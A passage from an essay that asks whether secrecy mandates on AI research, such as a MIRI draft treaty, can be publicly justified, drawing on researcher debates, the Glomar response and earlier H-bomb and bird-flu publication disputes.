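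It also helped that each dispute concerned a particular document with a known author. The public knew roughly what was missing, and somebody had a strong motive to get it released. MIRI's draft would prevent much of the forbidden research, so there might be no article to argue about and no author to complain. If the division banned a harmless line of work, it could be that nobody, including the division, would ever learn what had been lost.

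Finally, both restrictions ended within months, and experts could then begin to check the reasons for them. The draft treaty has no end date, although Scher and colleagues intend it to last only until developers can proceed safely.

### Whether researchers may set their own rules

AI safety researchers have argued about who should decide which results to withhold. In an online discussion, one researcher proposed that people who work on AI alignment debate which of their results to keep secret. David Manheim replied that the people whom guidelines affect should help write them, and that guidelines imposed from outside make researchers defensive. The first researcher answered that the guidelines would cover only alignment researchers' own work, and that the aim was to withhold results from other AI developers, most of whom did not share alignment researchers' assumptions about the risk.

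Manheim accepted that individuals and organisations had to make some of these decisions themselves. But he thought it unwise for the safety community to agree, without input from the wider research community, on semi-public rules about what to withhold from everyone else. Another participant suggested starting with a more modest step, such as a list of trusted people who would give confidential advice.

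The first researcher has a good reply if the rules are voluntary. A scientist who decides not to publish her own idea does not coerce anyone, so the public justification principle does not require her to get others' agreement. Millidge's experience still gives her a reason to consult them.

Manheim's point is much stronger once a norm becomes law, because a secrecy mandate would bind the developers whom the first researcher wanted to leave out. They disagree about the danger of AI, but that alone is not a reason to exclude them. Consulting them would not reveal the dangerous results, since people can discuss what kinds of research to withhold without seeing any of it.

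### Justifying a rule by its category

Defenders of secrecy mandates can build on this by arguing that citizens need to assess only the category of information a law covers, which they can do without seeing an example. Nobody has to read a bomb design to understand why a government might forbid publishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an extreme case, the "Glomar response", in which an agency refuses even to confirm that a document exists because doing so would reveal what it is protecting. According to the entry, a general rule permitting such responses can survive publicity if the public can debate the legitimate grounds for them and procedural checks are in place.

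This defence works well when people already agree that the category is dangerous. By 1979, people knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The same defence would easily work for a law that banned publishing working attacks on widely used encryption until people had replaced that encryption. Even Tess, who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely, has a reason to stop criminals from reading her bank's messages.

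A ban on general improvements in AI training is harder to defend, because people disagree about whether such improvements are dangerous at all. They also make ordinary, useful models cheaper. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do little damage outside AI, but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. A narrower ban, perhaps on methods that would let hobbyists train the most capable models, would do less damage, but its supporters might have trouble showing that any such methods exist without describing one.

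People can also disagree about whether a particular piece of work belongs in a well-defined category. In the *Progressive* case, the Act defined restricted data, but the two sides still disagreed about how much of Morland's article was secret. In the bird flu case, eighteen people who had the same papers split over whether one paper was too dangerous to publish. Citizens who accept the category therefore still have a reason to ask who applies it, and whether anyone who has seen the material is free to disagree in public.
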